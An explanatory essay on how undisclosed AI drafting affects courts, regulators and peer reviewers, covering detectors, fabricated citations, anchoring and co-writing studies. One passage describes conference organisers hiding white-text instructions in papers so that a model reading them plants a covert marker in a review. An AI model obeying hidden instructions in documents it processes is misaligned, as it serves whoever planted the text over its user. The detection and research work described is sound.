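# Undisclosed AI Influence on Institutions That Must Give Public Reasons

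## What public reasons are for and who must give them

Public reasons are the written justification that an institution must give for a decision, either to the people affected or to everyone. Courts give them in opinions, and government agencies give them when they issue regulations. Scientific journals collect them from peer reviewers, the specialists who assess submitted papers. A court, agency or reviewing panel with such a duty is a reason-giving body. The people who created these duties assumed that a person would write the reasons.

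Judges' staff, officials and reviewers now write some of the reasons their institutions must give with language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by predicting likely continuations. Often nobody tells the losing party, the reviewing court or the public. Undisclosed AI influence means any effect of AI output on a decision, or on its stated reasons, that the readers of those reasons are not told about. How much it matters depends on what the reasons were supposed to do, and for whom.

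### An opinion, a regulation and a referee's report

When a judge in an American federal court tries a civil case without a jury, Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to "find the facts specially" and to state the conclusions of law separately, either aloud on the record or in a written opinion. The judge owes this to both sides, but it is more useful to the loser. The loser's lawyer can look for a mistake of law or a finding that the evidence does not support, and raise it with a court of appeals. If the lawyer finds neither, they can advise the client not to spend money on an appeal.

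Most judicial decisions come with no such explanation. Juries give no reasons and usually may not. Rule 52 excuses judges from stating findings on many motions. According to Frederick Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions. Between 1986 and 2008, the number of federal appeals rose by 110 percent while the number of appeals judges rose by 15 percent, and the judges coped partly by explaining less. Chad Oldfather's *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008) notes that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disposed of roughly 60 percent of its cases between 1989 and 1996 with single-sentence orders. So the duty to give reasons covers fewer decisions than its reputation suggests, and the courts that have this duty were short of time for writing long before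 AI could help.

A regulator owes its reasons to a wider audience. When a U.S. federal agency wants to limit a pollutant, for example, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it to announce the proposal, let interested persons comment, and include in the final rule "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. A manufacturer that dislikes the rule can sue. The court then applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which it sets aside agency action that the agency has not reasonably explained. The court bases its review on the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided.

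The duty also gives the manufacturer some power before any lawsuit. As the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw points out in *Reasoned Administration* (2007), an agency that must explain itself in court has to address the serious points commenters raise. But neighbours who want the agency to enforce an existing rule against a polluting plant generally have no right to a hearing or to court review of a refusal, and so, Mashaw observes, no right to reasons.

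The third case is the referee's report. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who write assessments. The editor then makes a decision and passes the reports to the authors. No statute requires this. The duty comes from professional norms, such as those in the Committee on Publication Ethics' *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers*. Under these guidelines, reviewers should be objective and constructive, and should do their fair share because peer review is "largely a reciprocal endeavour" in which researchers assess other people's papers because other people assess theirs. Unlike a judge, a referee writes reasons for a decision that someone else makes.

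Rejected authors can revise the paper, send it to another journal or complain to the editor. Journals rarely allow a real appeal, and no higher body exists to rehear the case. Few outsiders can check the reasons, either, since COPE's guidelines tell reviewers to reveal nothing about a manuscript or its review beyond what the journal releases. Some journals now publish referees' reports. *Nature* has done so since June 2025 for every newly submitted research paper that it publishes, where previously authors could choose. But reports on rejected papers stay private, and those are the ones that rejected authors would most want a third party to read.

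### What the reasons do

In a 1984 case about a public servant's right to an explanation, Michael Kirby, then president of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, listed the benefits of giving reasons. Australia's highest court overturned the ruling, holding that only the legislature should impose a general duty on officials to give reasons. But Mark Weinberg, a judge in Victoria, repeats the list in *Adequate, Sufficient and Excessive Reasons* (2014) and adds that nobody has seriously doubted the merits of giving reasons, even counting the cost and delay.

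Kirby began with the losing party, who needs reasons to decide whether to challenge the decision or let it stand. Reasons also show the loser whether anyone listened. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about people whose welfare payments the state had cut off, the US Supreme Court held that the official should state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence relied on, to show that the decision rested on the hearing and the law. Mashaw interprets this requirement as a way to keep the hearing from being a charade.

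Reasons also let a higher body, such as a reviewing court, check that the decision-maker considered what the law required and excluded what did not belong, without rehearing the whole case. This check is worth little if the decision actually rested on other reasons, in which case lawyers call the stated reason a pretext.

Having to write reasons also affects how the writer decides. Open Casebook's *Lansford-Coaldale Joint Water Authority v. Tonolli Corp*, a teaching edition of a water-pollution case, justifies Rule 52 partly on the ground that having to state findings makes the trial judge take greater care. Judges say a result "won't write" when they have settled on a winner but find, while writing the justification, that the argument fails and they have to think again.

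Oldfather checked the claim that writing out reasons improves judges' decisions against psychological research on putting thoughts into words, and found that it mostly holds. Spelling out the steps helps people with problems they solve in logical steps. But describing what one saw can make performance worse on other tasks, such as recognising a face, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Oldfather therefore expects writing to change nothing in easy cases, to improve most decisions that turn on legal analysis, and sometimes to harm judgments that depend on many details at once, such as whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury more than inform it. In those judgments, the judge may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words, and become more confident too. Oldfather concedes that the experiments took place in settings very unlike a courtroom, so the harm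 in real cases is a conjecture. The benefit also depends on who does the writing, and Oldfather adds that most American judges already edit their law clerks' drafts more often than they write from scratch.

The last function concerns other people's cases. Schauer set out the theory in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one whenever rain is forecast. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives because it invaded privacy. That reason reached well past contraceptives, and litigants soon used it in other kinds of cases. Giving a reason thus resembles making a promise, because other people rely on it and the court is presumptively committed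 to following it in later cases.

Courts do break these promises. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements that barred Black buyers from houses, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's own act once a court enforces it. Applied consistently, that reasoning would have covered every will and trespass complaint with a racial motive, but the Court never took it that far. Schauer also accepts that a court may sensibly give narrow reasons, or none, because it cannot foresee the cases that a broad one would decide. A careless sentence does the most lasting harm in a court opinion, because later lawyers will quote it whether the judge agonised over it or only skimmed it after a language model wrote it. Peer review has no equivalent, since a report on one paper has no authority over the next.

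Mashaw thinks all of these accounts miss something because they treat reasons as a tool for some other end, such as accurate decisions or obedient officials. On that view, an official explains a decision to a powerless citizen mainly so that the citizen can alert a court or legislature when something has gone wrong. Yet European law requires reasons even for general acts that no private person may be able to challenge directly. Mashaw's explanation is that to live under unreasoned authority is "to be treated as a mere object of the law or political power", whereas a democracy has a duty to treat its citizens as people who can weigh an argument for themselves. If that is right, people are entitled to reasons even when giving them would not change any outcome.

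Mashaw also makes a more practical point, building on the sociologist Max Weber. Unelected officials claim obedience because of what they know, and their explanations are the only evidence that they have used that knowledge. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in a 1972 case about a teacher whom a state university declined to rehire, rejected the complaint that explanations were too much work: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." Explanations are weaker evidence now, because a language model makes it easy to give reasons even when none exist.

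### Outcome, thinking and text

Every reasoned decision has an outcome, the thinking that produced it, and a published text that justifies it. The outcome is who won the case, what the regulation requires, or whether the journal accepted the paper. The thinking happens in the decision-makers' heads and conversations, so outsiders can read the text but can't see the thinking behind the decision.

Written reasons have never matched the thinking behind them very well. The Legal Realists, a group of American scholars prominent in the 1930s, argued that judges tend to see the right result at once and look for legal support afterwards. Schauer regards it as close to conventional wisdom that opinions present a judge's choices as if earlier cases had compelled them. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge for decades, says his colleagues like to claim that they merely apply the law, which deflects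 the losing side's anger. Weinberg cites an Australian tribunal whose report, despite running to 178 pages, failed in the court's view to disclose its reasoning.

It matters whether a judge or a machine writes an opinion, even one that rationalises the result, partly because deciding and justifying overlap. According to Oldfather, justifying a decision often changes its grounds and occasionally changes who wins. A judge who looks for legal support can also fail to find any, and that failure is useful information. A language model will produce fluent support for nearly any result its user asks for, so a judge who relies on one may seldom learn that a result lacks legal support.

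AI can affect the outcome, the thinking behind it, or the text that justifies it. It affects the outcome when a benefits office has a model sort applications into grants and refusals and an official signs the list. It affects the thinking when a judge reads a model's summary before the parties' own arguments, or starts from a model's draft. The judge may then be influenced by anchoring, the pull of a first number, view or draft on a later judgment even when the person tries to judge afresh, or by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. AI affects the text when someone uses a model to tidy the prose or to write the whole justification after the decision. The best-known error here is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, study or quotation that does not exist. Language models produce these because they predict likely text, and a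 made-up reference can be as likely as a real one.

Some of these influences are easier to detect than others. Anyone who looks up a fabricated citation will discover the fabrication. An AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, can at best flag suspicious wording. It can't detect a model's influence on a judge who formed a view of the case from the model's summary and then wrote every word without AI. A drafting record, which includes the prompts, AI outputs and successive drafts, would reveal more if the institution keeps one and lets someone read it.

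The damage also varies with the use of AI and the institution. Software that fixes the grammar of a finished opinion leaves the judge's reasoning alone. If the judge decides and a model then writes the opinion, the parties still get a human decision, but the judge no longer tests it by writing out the reasons. If a model recommends the result and also writes the reasons, an appeals court may receive an opinion with no visible fault that describes reasoning nobody did. In peer review, a text produced this way would usually go only to the editor and the authors.

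## Where AI enters the drafting of reasons, and how it is detected

Before anyone signs a written decision, someone summarizes the evidence, looks for authorities, settles which questions the decision must answer, chooses a result, writes a draft and edits the prose. Judges, officials and referees now use AI at all of these stages, and readers can seldom tell from the finished text which stages involved it.

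### From the record to the finished text

A judge starts with the record, which can be enormous. In a challenge to a 2021 Texas election law, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, had testimony from about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript to review. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes loading the record into Merlin, a commercial search tool with a language model attached, and asking it to explain how Texans vote from their cars at the kerb. An intern wrote a similar summary by hand from one witness's testimony. Merlin answered within seconds, drew on several witnesses and cited the transcript. But it omitted two details that the intern had included, that the process can take more than 45 minutes and that the disputed law requires a private helper to sign an oath.

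The intern and the tool had different assignments, so the comparison wasn't fair. Still, a summary can tilt a case without containing an error. A judge who worked only from Merlin's version would have an accurate account of kerbside voting that left out two of its burdens, and nobody reading the opinion would notice the omission. Rodriguez used the summary to locate testimony, which is safer. Judge Scott Schlegel of a Louisiana appeals court told the ABA Journal that he has AI search long case records and summarise testimony. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in southern California, uses it to prepare timelines and summarise transcripts before settlement conferences.

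Agencies face a version of this problem too, because the public sends them thousands of comments. Goldberg (2026), in *An Assessment Of EPA's Progress In Deploying Artificial Intelligence In Regulatory Decision-Making*, reviews the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) published list of AI uses. One regional office is piloting a tool that summarises public comments and drafts the agency's replies. The EPA doesn't class this use as high-impact because, it says, the output is not the "principal basis" for any decision. But if the summary omits a serious objection, the official who signs the rule may never learn of it or answer it.

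After establishing the facts, drafters look for authorities, and AI can influence which ones they find. The EPA already uses machine learning to rank scientific papers for the staff who revise national air-quality standards. Staff may never read a low-ranked study, so the final rule can discuss every paper they read and still depend on a ranking that its readers don't see. Similarly, a legal search tool may show a judge a real case that supports a point while listing a better case against it further down.

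Framing the issues is harder to pin down because it often consists only of a question that somebody types. Rodriguez described his method to Minnesota Lawyer (2026) with a hypothetical age-discrimination case in which one side asks for judgment without a trial. He would upload everything, then ask the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. That is a sensible way to start, but it is also the question the employee would want asked. A judge who asked which documents support the employer's explanation would get different evidence. In technical cases, Goddard asks AI what questions a judge should put to the parties. She says some of the suggestions are junk, but they help her think.

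The clearest documented case of AI proposing the outcome is SweetREX. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, pitched the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. According to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, its developer, Christopher Sweet, said it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes a plan to run every HUD regulation through the tool, which would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Attorneys would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

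People formally stayed in charge, but DOGE's instructions to staff made the proposed deletions "the default case". An employee who disagreed with the AI's proposal had to say so in a spreadsheet and give a rationale, while one who agreed didn't have to write anything. This is backwards for a body that owes the public reasons for what it does. Nobody outside HUD seems to know whether the department acted on any of the proposals. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would settle the question.

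AI saves the most time in drafting, and the US Department of Transportation has been unusually open about wanting those savings. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how to write regulations with its version of Gemini, according to records and staff interviews reported by ProPublica. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that most of what goes into the preamble of a regulatory document is "word salad". He typed in a topic suggested by someone in the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, though one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

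An agency explains its rule in the preamble, so the presenter's "word salad" was the public reasons. The demonstration produced reasons for a rule that didn't exist. At a later meeting the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. By then the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, not yet published, a staff member told ProPublica.

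### A judge tests an AI draft against his own

Rodriguez gives the most detailed comparison between a judge's reasons and an AI's. He wrote his 130 pages of findings in the election case in the usual way. After publishing them, he asked Merlin, which was using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for findings and conclusions on one claim, that a limit on paid canvassing in the presence of mail ballots violated the First Amendment. He kept his published order out of the system so that it couldn't influence the result.

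The first draft was poor, with only two or three relevant pages out of 12. It discussed parties who had already left the case and was vague about which plaintiffs had the right to sue over the canvassing limit. It also applied strict scrutiny, the demanding legal test that the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspects that Merlin used it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If he is right, the draft applied the correct test for a reason that no court could defend, and a reader would have had no way to know.

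On his second attempt, he asked only for facts, named the plaintiffs, and specified the headings and topics. The ten pages that came back impressed him. They gave specific, accurate examples, such as a group that had cancelled its candidate forums and a teachers' union that had moved from canvassing to texts and phone calls.

Rodriguez later said that with such tools the parties could have had their answer in two months instead of ten, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the good draft covered the facts of only one claim and, more importantly, the prompt came from a judge who had already decided the case. It asked for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, although whether it had done so was one of the questions at trial. Rodriguez acknowledges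 that he had to build judgments and assumptions into the prompt. A judge who used the same prompt before deciding would receive ten persuasive pages for the plaintiffs, and could presumably get ten for Texas by asking for the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and today's models are far better, so the complaints about relevance are probably out of date. The problem with the prompt remains, because a better model follows a slanted instruction more skilfully.

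In that article Rodriguez said he did not use AI to draft orders that he would file. By April 2026, Minnesota Lawyer listed him among three judges who use it to help draft rulings and orders. All three said they don't rely on it to decide the case and that they edit its output, much as they would a template. Goddard uses it for first drafts of some orders too.

Editing with AI can easily turn into writing with it by accident, though Schlegel sees no issue with judges using AI to proofread or edit a draft opinion. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had language models polish referees' reports. If the user also uploaded the paper under review, or forgot to tell the model to preserve the content, the model could add new material. A referee who thinks they have only fixed their grammar may therefore sign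 a criticism they never made.

### How common each use is

A survey in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much federal judges use AI. It was emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research (30 percent), followed by reviewing documents (15.5 percent). Two judges (1.8 percent) used AI to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions. Two said they used it to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

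These figures are probably too low. Judges may be reluctant to admit using AI, although those most interested in it may also have been the most eager to reply. Fifteen judges named AI tools they used, then said they didn't use AI in their work. The categories are also unclear. Thirty percent use AI for legal research and under five percent use it to inform decisions, but a judge's legal research presumably informs decisions. The survey is also a year old.

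Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, with legal research at 39.8 percent, and several said they didn't know what their staff did. Only a fifth formally prohibit AI in chambers, and about a quarter have no official policy. One judge reported using no AI tools but having a spouse who does and who passes on the research. That judge could honestly comply with a rule requiring judges to disclose their own AI use without revealing this.

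The evidence on agencies is fragmentary and comes from leaked meeting notes, documents that campaigners obtained under freedom-of-information law, and the inventories that agencies publish. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inventory grew from 54 AI uses in 2024 to 129 a year later, 61 of them at the tax service. Such counts include IT support as well as uses that might affect a decision. Goldberg found that many of the EPA's entries were for things like scheduling and helpdesk chat, and judged that real use in consequential regulation was still limited. Inventories can also omit tools that a reader would want to know about, as HUD's does with SweetREX.

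None of this lets an outsider connect AI to a particular rule. Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, writes that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings, so someone who wants to challenge a rule on that ground doesn't know which rule to challenge (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* that new guidance leaves agencies to work out which AI-related materials they must preserve. The prompts and early drafts behind a rule could therefore be gone before anyone asks for them.

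### What a detector measures

That leaves the text itself. AI-text detectors come in two main kinds, and both look only at wording.

The older kind of detector needs no training on examples. It runs the passage through a language model and measures how surprising each word is given the words before it, a quantity called perplexity. Language models favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But people also write predictable prose, and courts and agencies produce a lot of boilerplate, so these detectors can mistake human writing for AI text. In tests by Saha and colleagues, the best detector of this kind, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only 70 percent of fully AI-generated reviews.

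The newer kind is a classifier. A company collects a very large set of human texts, has language models write counterparts to them, and trains a network to tell the two apart. Pangram and GPTZero, both commercial products, work like this. Pangram cuts a document into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words, gives each window a probability of containing AI text, and flags it if the probability exceeds 0.75. A document's score is its percentage of flagged windows. So a score of 100 percent does not mean that a machine wrote every word, as the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) explains in a post on screening papers for one of its tracks. When it shrank the windows to about 100 words, the share of the same papers scoring 90 percent or more dropped from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. In a test on ten passages, Pangram never flagged one in which AI had written only the last fifth or less. A few AI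 sentences inside a judge's own paragraph would probably go undetected.

The best-known count comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI research conferences, which publishes all its peer reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's detection software on the reviews for the 2026 meeting. The software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi was writing for Pangram, which sells the software, and the post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. Emi gives the total as 70,000 reviews, but 21 percent fits the 75,800 that Naddaf reported in *Nature*.

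Emi checked the method on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before generative AI was widely available, so any AI the software found there had to be a mistake. There were more than 10,000 of these reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The software marked none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited to some degree, an error rate of roughly 0.1 percent.

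The control can't rule out that the detector mislabels human reviews polished by AI, because hardly anyone was using a chatbot to tidy up reviews in 2022. To test for this, Saha and colleagues took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, had language models produce new versions with varying amounts of human input, and ran five detectors on the results. Pangram caught 98.3 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, which agrees with the company's own account. But it labelled 3.1 percent of the AI-polished human reviews as "AI", and GPTZero did the same to 3.4 percent. ICLR lets reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21 percent figure may be too high.

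If their error rates carry over to ICLR and, as a worst case for Pangram, every review not generated by AI was polished with AI, then about 1,900 of the 15,899 flagged reviews would be polished human work. The true share of AI-generated reviews would then be about 19 percent, so polishing alone would not explain most of the flagged reviews.

The more serious doubt concerns reviewers who read the paper, wrote notes and had a model turn them into a review. Saha and colleagues simulated these reviews as well. The models expanded notes averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679, so most of the wording came from a machine and the assessment came from a person. The researchers consider such reviews mixed and warn that current detectors class them as fully AI-generated. An unknown share of the 15,899 may be mixed. Whether those reviewers did something wrong depends on whether one objects to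 AI writing the prose or to AI making the judgment, and the detector assesses only the prose.

Emi tries to test whether AI influenced reviewers' judgments as well as their wording. Reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores on average. Emi reasons that the scores should match if reviewers used AI only to express their own opinions, so some must be letting it decide the verdict too. This is suggestive, but reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and a hurried reviewer might both rely on a chatbot and score generously. Detection is harder when AI supplies the judgment but not the wording. A referee or judge can ask a model who should win and then write up its answer by hand, and even a perfect detector would classify the text as fully human.

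### How many flagged texts are human

A detector's error rate means little until one knows how common AI text is in the pile. Let p be the share of texts that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Then the fraction of flagged texts that people wrote is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

Saha and colleagues found that GPTZero catches 95.8 percent of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. If the rates were the same for court opinions, and AI had written 100 of 10,000 opinions, GPTZero would flag about 96 of those and 99 of the 9,900 written by humans, so just over half of the flagged opinions would be human-written. If AI had written 2,000 of the 10,000, GPTZero would flag 1,916 correctly and 80 wrongly, so only 4 percent of the flagged opinions would be human-written.

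Pangram claims a much lower error rate on human text, 1 in 10,000, which would mean wrongly flagging only about one opinion in the first example. But if every human judge had run their finished draft through a chatbot for grammar, the 3.1 percent rate would apply, and Pangram would flag about 307 human opinions alongside 98 from AI. Three in four of the flagged opinions would then be a judge's own work. These rates come from referees' reports and may not hold for judicial prose. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a detector is better at estimating the share of AI text in a large collection than at showing whether a particular person used AI. ICLR declined to act on detector results alone.

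Hidden instructions can reveal AI use without guesswork about style. In 2026 the organisers of another machine-learning conference, ICML, hid instructions in white text in the papers they sent out for review, so that a model reading the file would plant a covert marker in the review it wrote. This catches only people who upload the file, and a court could hardly hide instructions in the parties' briefs.

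### Why invented cases give AI away

Courts have mostly learned of AI in judgments from litigants who noticed mistakes, rather than from detection software. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors such as made-up quotations, the ABA Journal reports.

The losing side has good reason to look up the cases a ruling cites, and each check shows whether the case exists. A fabricated citation is fairly strong evidence that a language model was used, since people rarely make up a case complete with a name and a reference. It isn't proof, because, as Rodriguez remarks, attorneys were hallucinating cases long before AI. A model's other effects on an opinion can't be checked this way. If a summary leaves out a witness's best point, a lawyer who knows the record well might notice, but would most likely blame the judge.

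Whether a court's AI use is discovered depends more on carelessness than on how much AI the court uses. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. A clerk who filed it would soon be found out. Research tools built for lawyers reduce the risk of fake cases by first retrieving real documents and then having the model answer from them. Jaitley and colleagues note that these tools are less effective at preventing errors such as misstating what a real case held, which a reader can catch only by reading the case.

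Chambers are also learning to check for hallucinated cases. Goddard and her clerks now use AI to do this before they send out an order. This protects the parties from a serious kind of error, but it also removes the one sign of AI that outsiders can reliably find, so the number of judges caught could fall while the number relying on AI drafts rises.

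## How an AI draft changes the judgment of the person who edits it

Three judges told Minnesota Lawyer that they draft rulings with AI but edit the output and don't rely on it to decide the case. They may be right about their own cases, but in several experiments, people who edited or extended a machine's text adopted much of its content while feeling fully in control. Even a sincere statement like the judges' is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't influence a ruling.

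An AI draft can influence its editor's judgment in four ways. It can suggest an outcome, such as an eight-month sentence or a ruling for the employer. It can determine which issues the editor discusses, because an argument missing from the draft is easy to forget. Its wording can lead the editor to adopt the views it expresses. And the editor may check it less carefully, because polished prose makes the work seem finished.

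Researchers have measured how much a suggested outcome influences judges, but the suggestion was a number or a risk score, never a draft opinion. They have also measured effects on the issues people raise and the views they hold, in studies where members of the public wrote short opinion pieces. They have no direct measure of how carefully people check a draft, so they use the amount of text people change as a proxy.

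### A suggested outcome

Psychologists study anchoring by showing one group a high number and another group a low one, then asking everyone for their own answer. They express the strength of the pull as an anchoring index:

index = (mean answer after the high anchor − mean answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors.

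The best-known legal example uses an anchor that nobody could mistake for evidence. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll two dice before they chose a sentence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), which adapts the test for an AI model, cites the result as proof that irrelevant numbers sway even experienced lawyers. The experimenters had loaded the dice to come up 3 or 9. According to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), those who rolled a 9 proposed eight months in prison on average, and those who rolled a 3 proposed five. So the index is

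(8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5

Kahneman rounds to whole months, so the exact figure could lie anywhere between a third and two-thirds.

If judges responded to a prison sentence proposed in an AI draft with the same index, a draft that proposed 24 months instead of 12 would lengthen the final sentence by six months on average. One judge might cut the 24 to 20, and another might raise the 12 to 14. Both could truthfully say that they had disagreed with the draft and edited it, but the defendant's sentence would still differ by six months depending on which number the software proposed.

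Dice contain no information about the crime, so any influence they have on a judge is a mistake. A competent model's draft does contain information about the case, so a judge who moves toward it may be acting sensibly. The index measures how far people move, not whether they should have. It also comes from a written scenario with no real defendant, and it would probably be smaller for a judge who had sat through a trial.

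Still, judges are not immune to bias. *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), written by a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, cites a study of 167 magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases affected decisions in ways that could produce errors. Judges say they weigh many factors when they set bail, but a 1975 study of real bail hearings found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Some of that may be ordinary agreement, because prosecutors and judges look at the same charges and criminal record.

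Most rulings pick a winner rather than set a number, so a model's drafts could influence them by favoring one kind of outcome. *Judge AI* (2026) gave off-the-shelf language models a case from an earlier experiment on judges. The models decided it competently, but like law students they tended toward formalism. They followed the law as written, whereas the human judges were more willing to disregard it when it led to a result they thought wrong. Some people would consider the models' formalism an improvement. But if judges absorb part of it from the drafts, it will push in the same direction in every courtroom that uses similar models. Law clerks' leanings differ from one clerk to the next and so partly cancel out.

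### Topics and opinions

Most later work on writing with AI starts from the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, much as email programs do. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other.

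Compared with unaided writers, people with the favourable assistant were twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Part of the effect came from paid participants accepting ready-made sentences to finish sooner, since those who wrote fastest moved furthest toward the model's side. But participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences with no help from the model and accepted only 11.5 percent whole. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the task, ample time for five sentences, shifted noticeably.

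All the participants then answered a survey without an assistant. Of the unaided writers, 35 percent said that social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Jakesch and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22, which means that the average answer moved by about a fifth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The critical assistant moved people the other way by 0.19. These effects are small by the conventions of psychology, but they came from a few minutes of writing. The survey was part of the same short session, so nobody knows whether the new views lasted until the next day.

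Few participants noticed the model's bias or its influence on them. When its suggestions matched their opinion, 10 percent disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. When the suggestions contradicted their opinion, 30 percent disagreed, and more than half still called them balanced. Only about a fifth of the participants whose opinion was contradicted thought the model had influenced their argument.

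Jakesch and colleagues don't claim to know how the influence works, but they doubt that the model simply persuaded writers with good arguments. Arguments should have changed the writers' views gradually, but they leaned the model's way from the first sentence. One possible explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm views infer what they think from what they say. If so, a judge without a firm view of a case may form one from the forty-page draft she signs.

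The researchers instructed their model to favour one side, whereas commercial products come with no such instruction. But a user can give one by accident, as Rodriguez did with his slanted prompt in the Texas election case. A judge who wrote such a prompt before deciding would be in roughly the position of Jakesch's participants.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, went back to the logs of these writing sessions to see how the assistant had affected the choice of topics. They kept 1,291 sessions with usable data and sorted both the model's suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and contact with friends. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. For example, if one writer in five would have mentioned loneliness without a suggestion about it, about half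 would after seeing one.

That figure overstates the model's influence, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so somebody who began with addiction would receive suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since writers were randomly assigned to an assistant, and it shows the same pattern. People with the critical assistant gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one gave more to global connections and to friends and family. The essays written with AI also covered a narrower range of topics.

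The influence extended to sentences that the writers composed themselves. When Bhat and colleagues removed all the text that participants had accepted from the model, a suggestion still multiplied the odds that the writer would mention its topic by 1.65. Their interviews with 19 new participants, held while replaying a recording of each person's writing session, help to explain why. Suggestions appeared before the writers had worked out what they thought, so they began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they wanted to say, and agreeing was easier. One participant who had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media ended up accepting criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another was sure they had stayed independent because they had rejected some suggestions.

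Rejecting a suggestion didn't stop it from influencing what people wrote about. Two participants who disliked the assistant's optimism kept their own opinions but spent their essays arguing against that optimism. A judge could likewise reject a draft's answer to a question and still devote the opinion to that question, even though the losing party's best argument was about something else.

This effect worries Dominguez Braswell most. A ruling rests on dozens of small choices that she calls micro-judgments, such as which brief to read first, which facts belong in the chronology and how to phrase the issue. A law clerk's memo already hides some of them from the judge. An AI tool produces the chronology, framing and outline in seconds and returns a polished answer, which she thinks is far more dangerous than invented cases. This is a working judge's opinion, not a research finding, but it fits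 what Bhat's participants described.

An AI draft may have a smaller effect in court because each side's lawyers have already told the judge which issues matter, and a party can complain on appeal that the court ignored its argument. This protects people with good lawyers, but a litigant without one, or a person whose interests no commenter raised before an agency, relies more on the decision-maker to think of points no one has mentioned.

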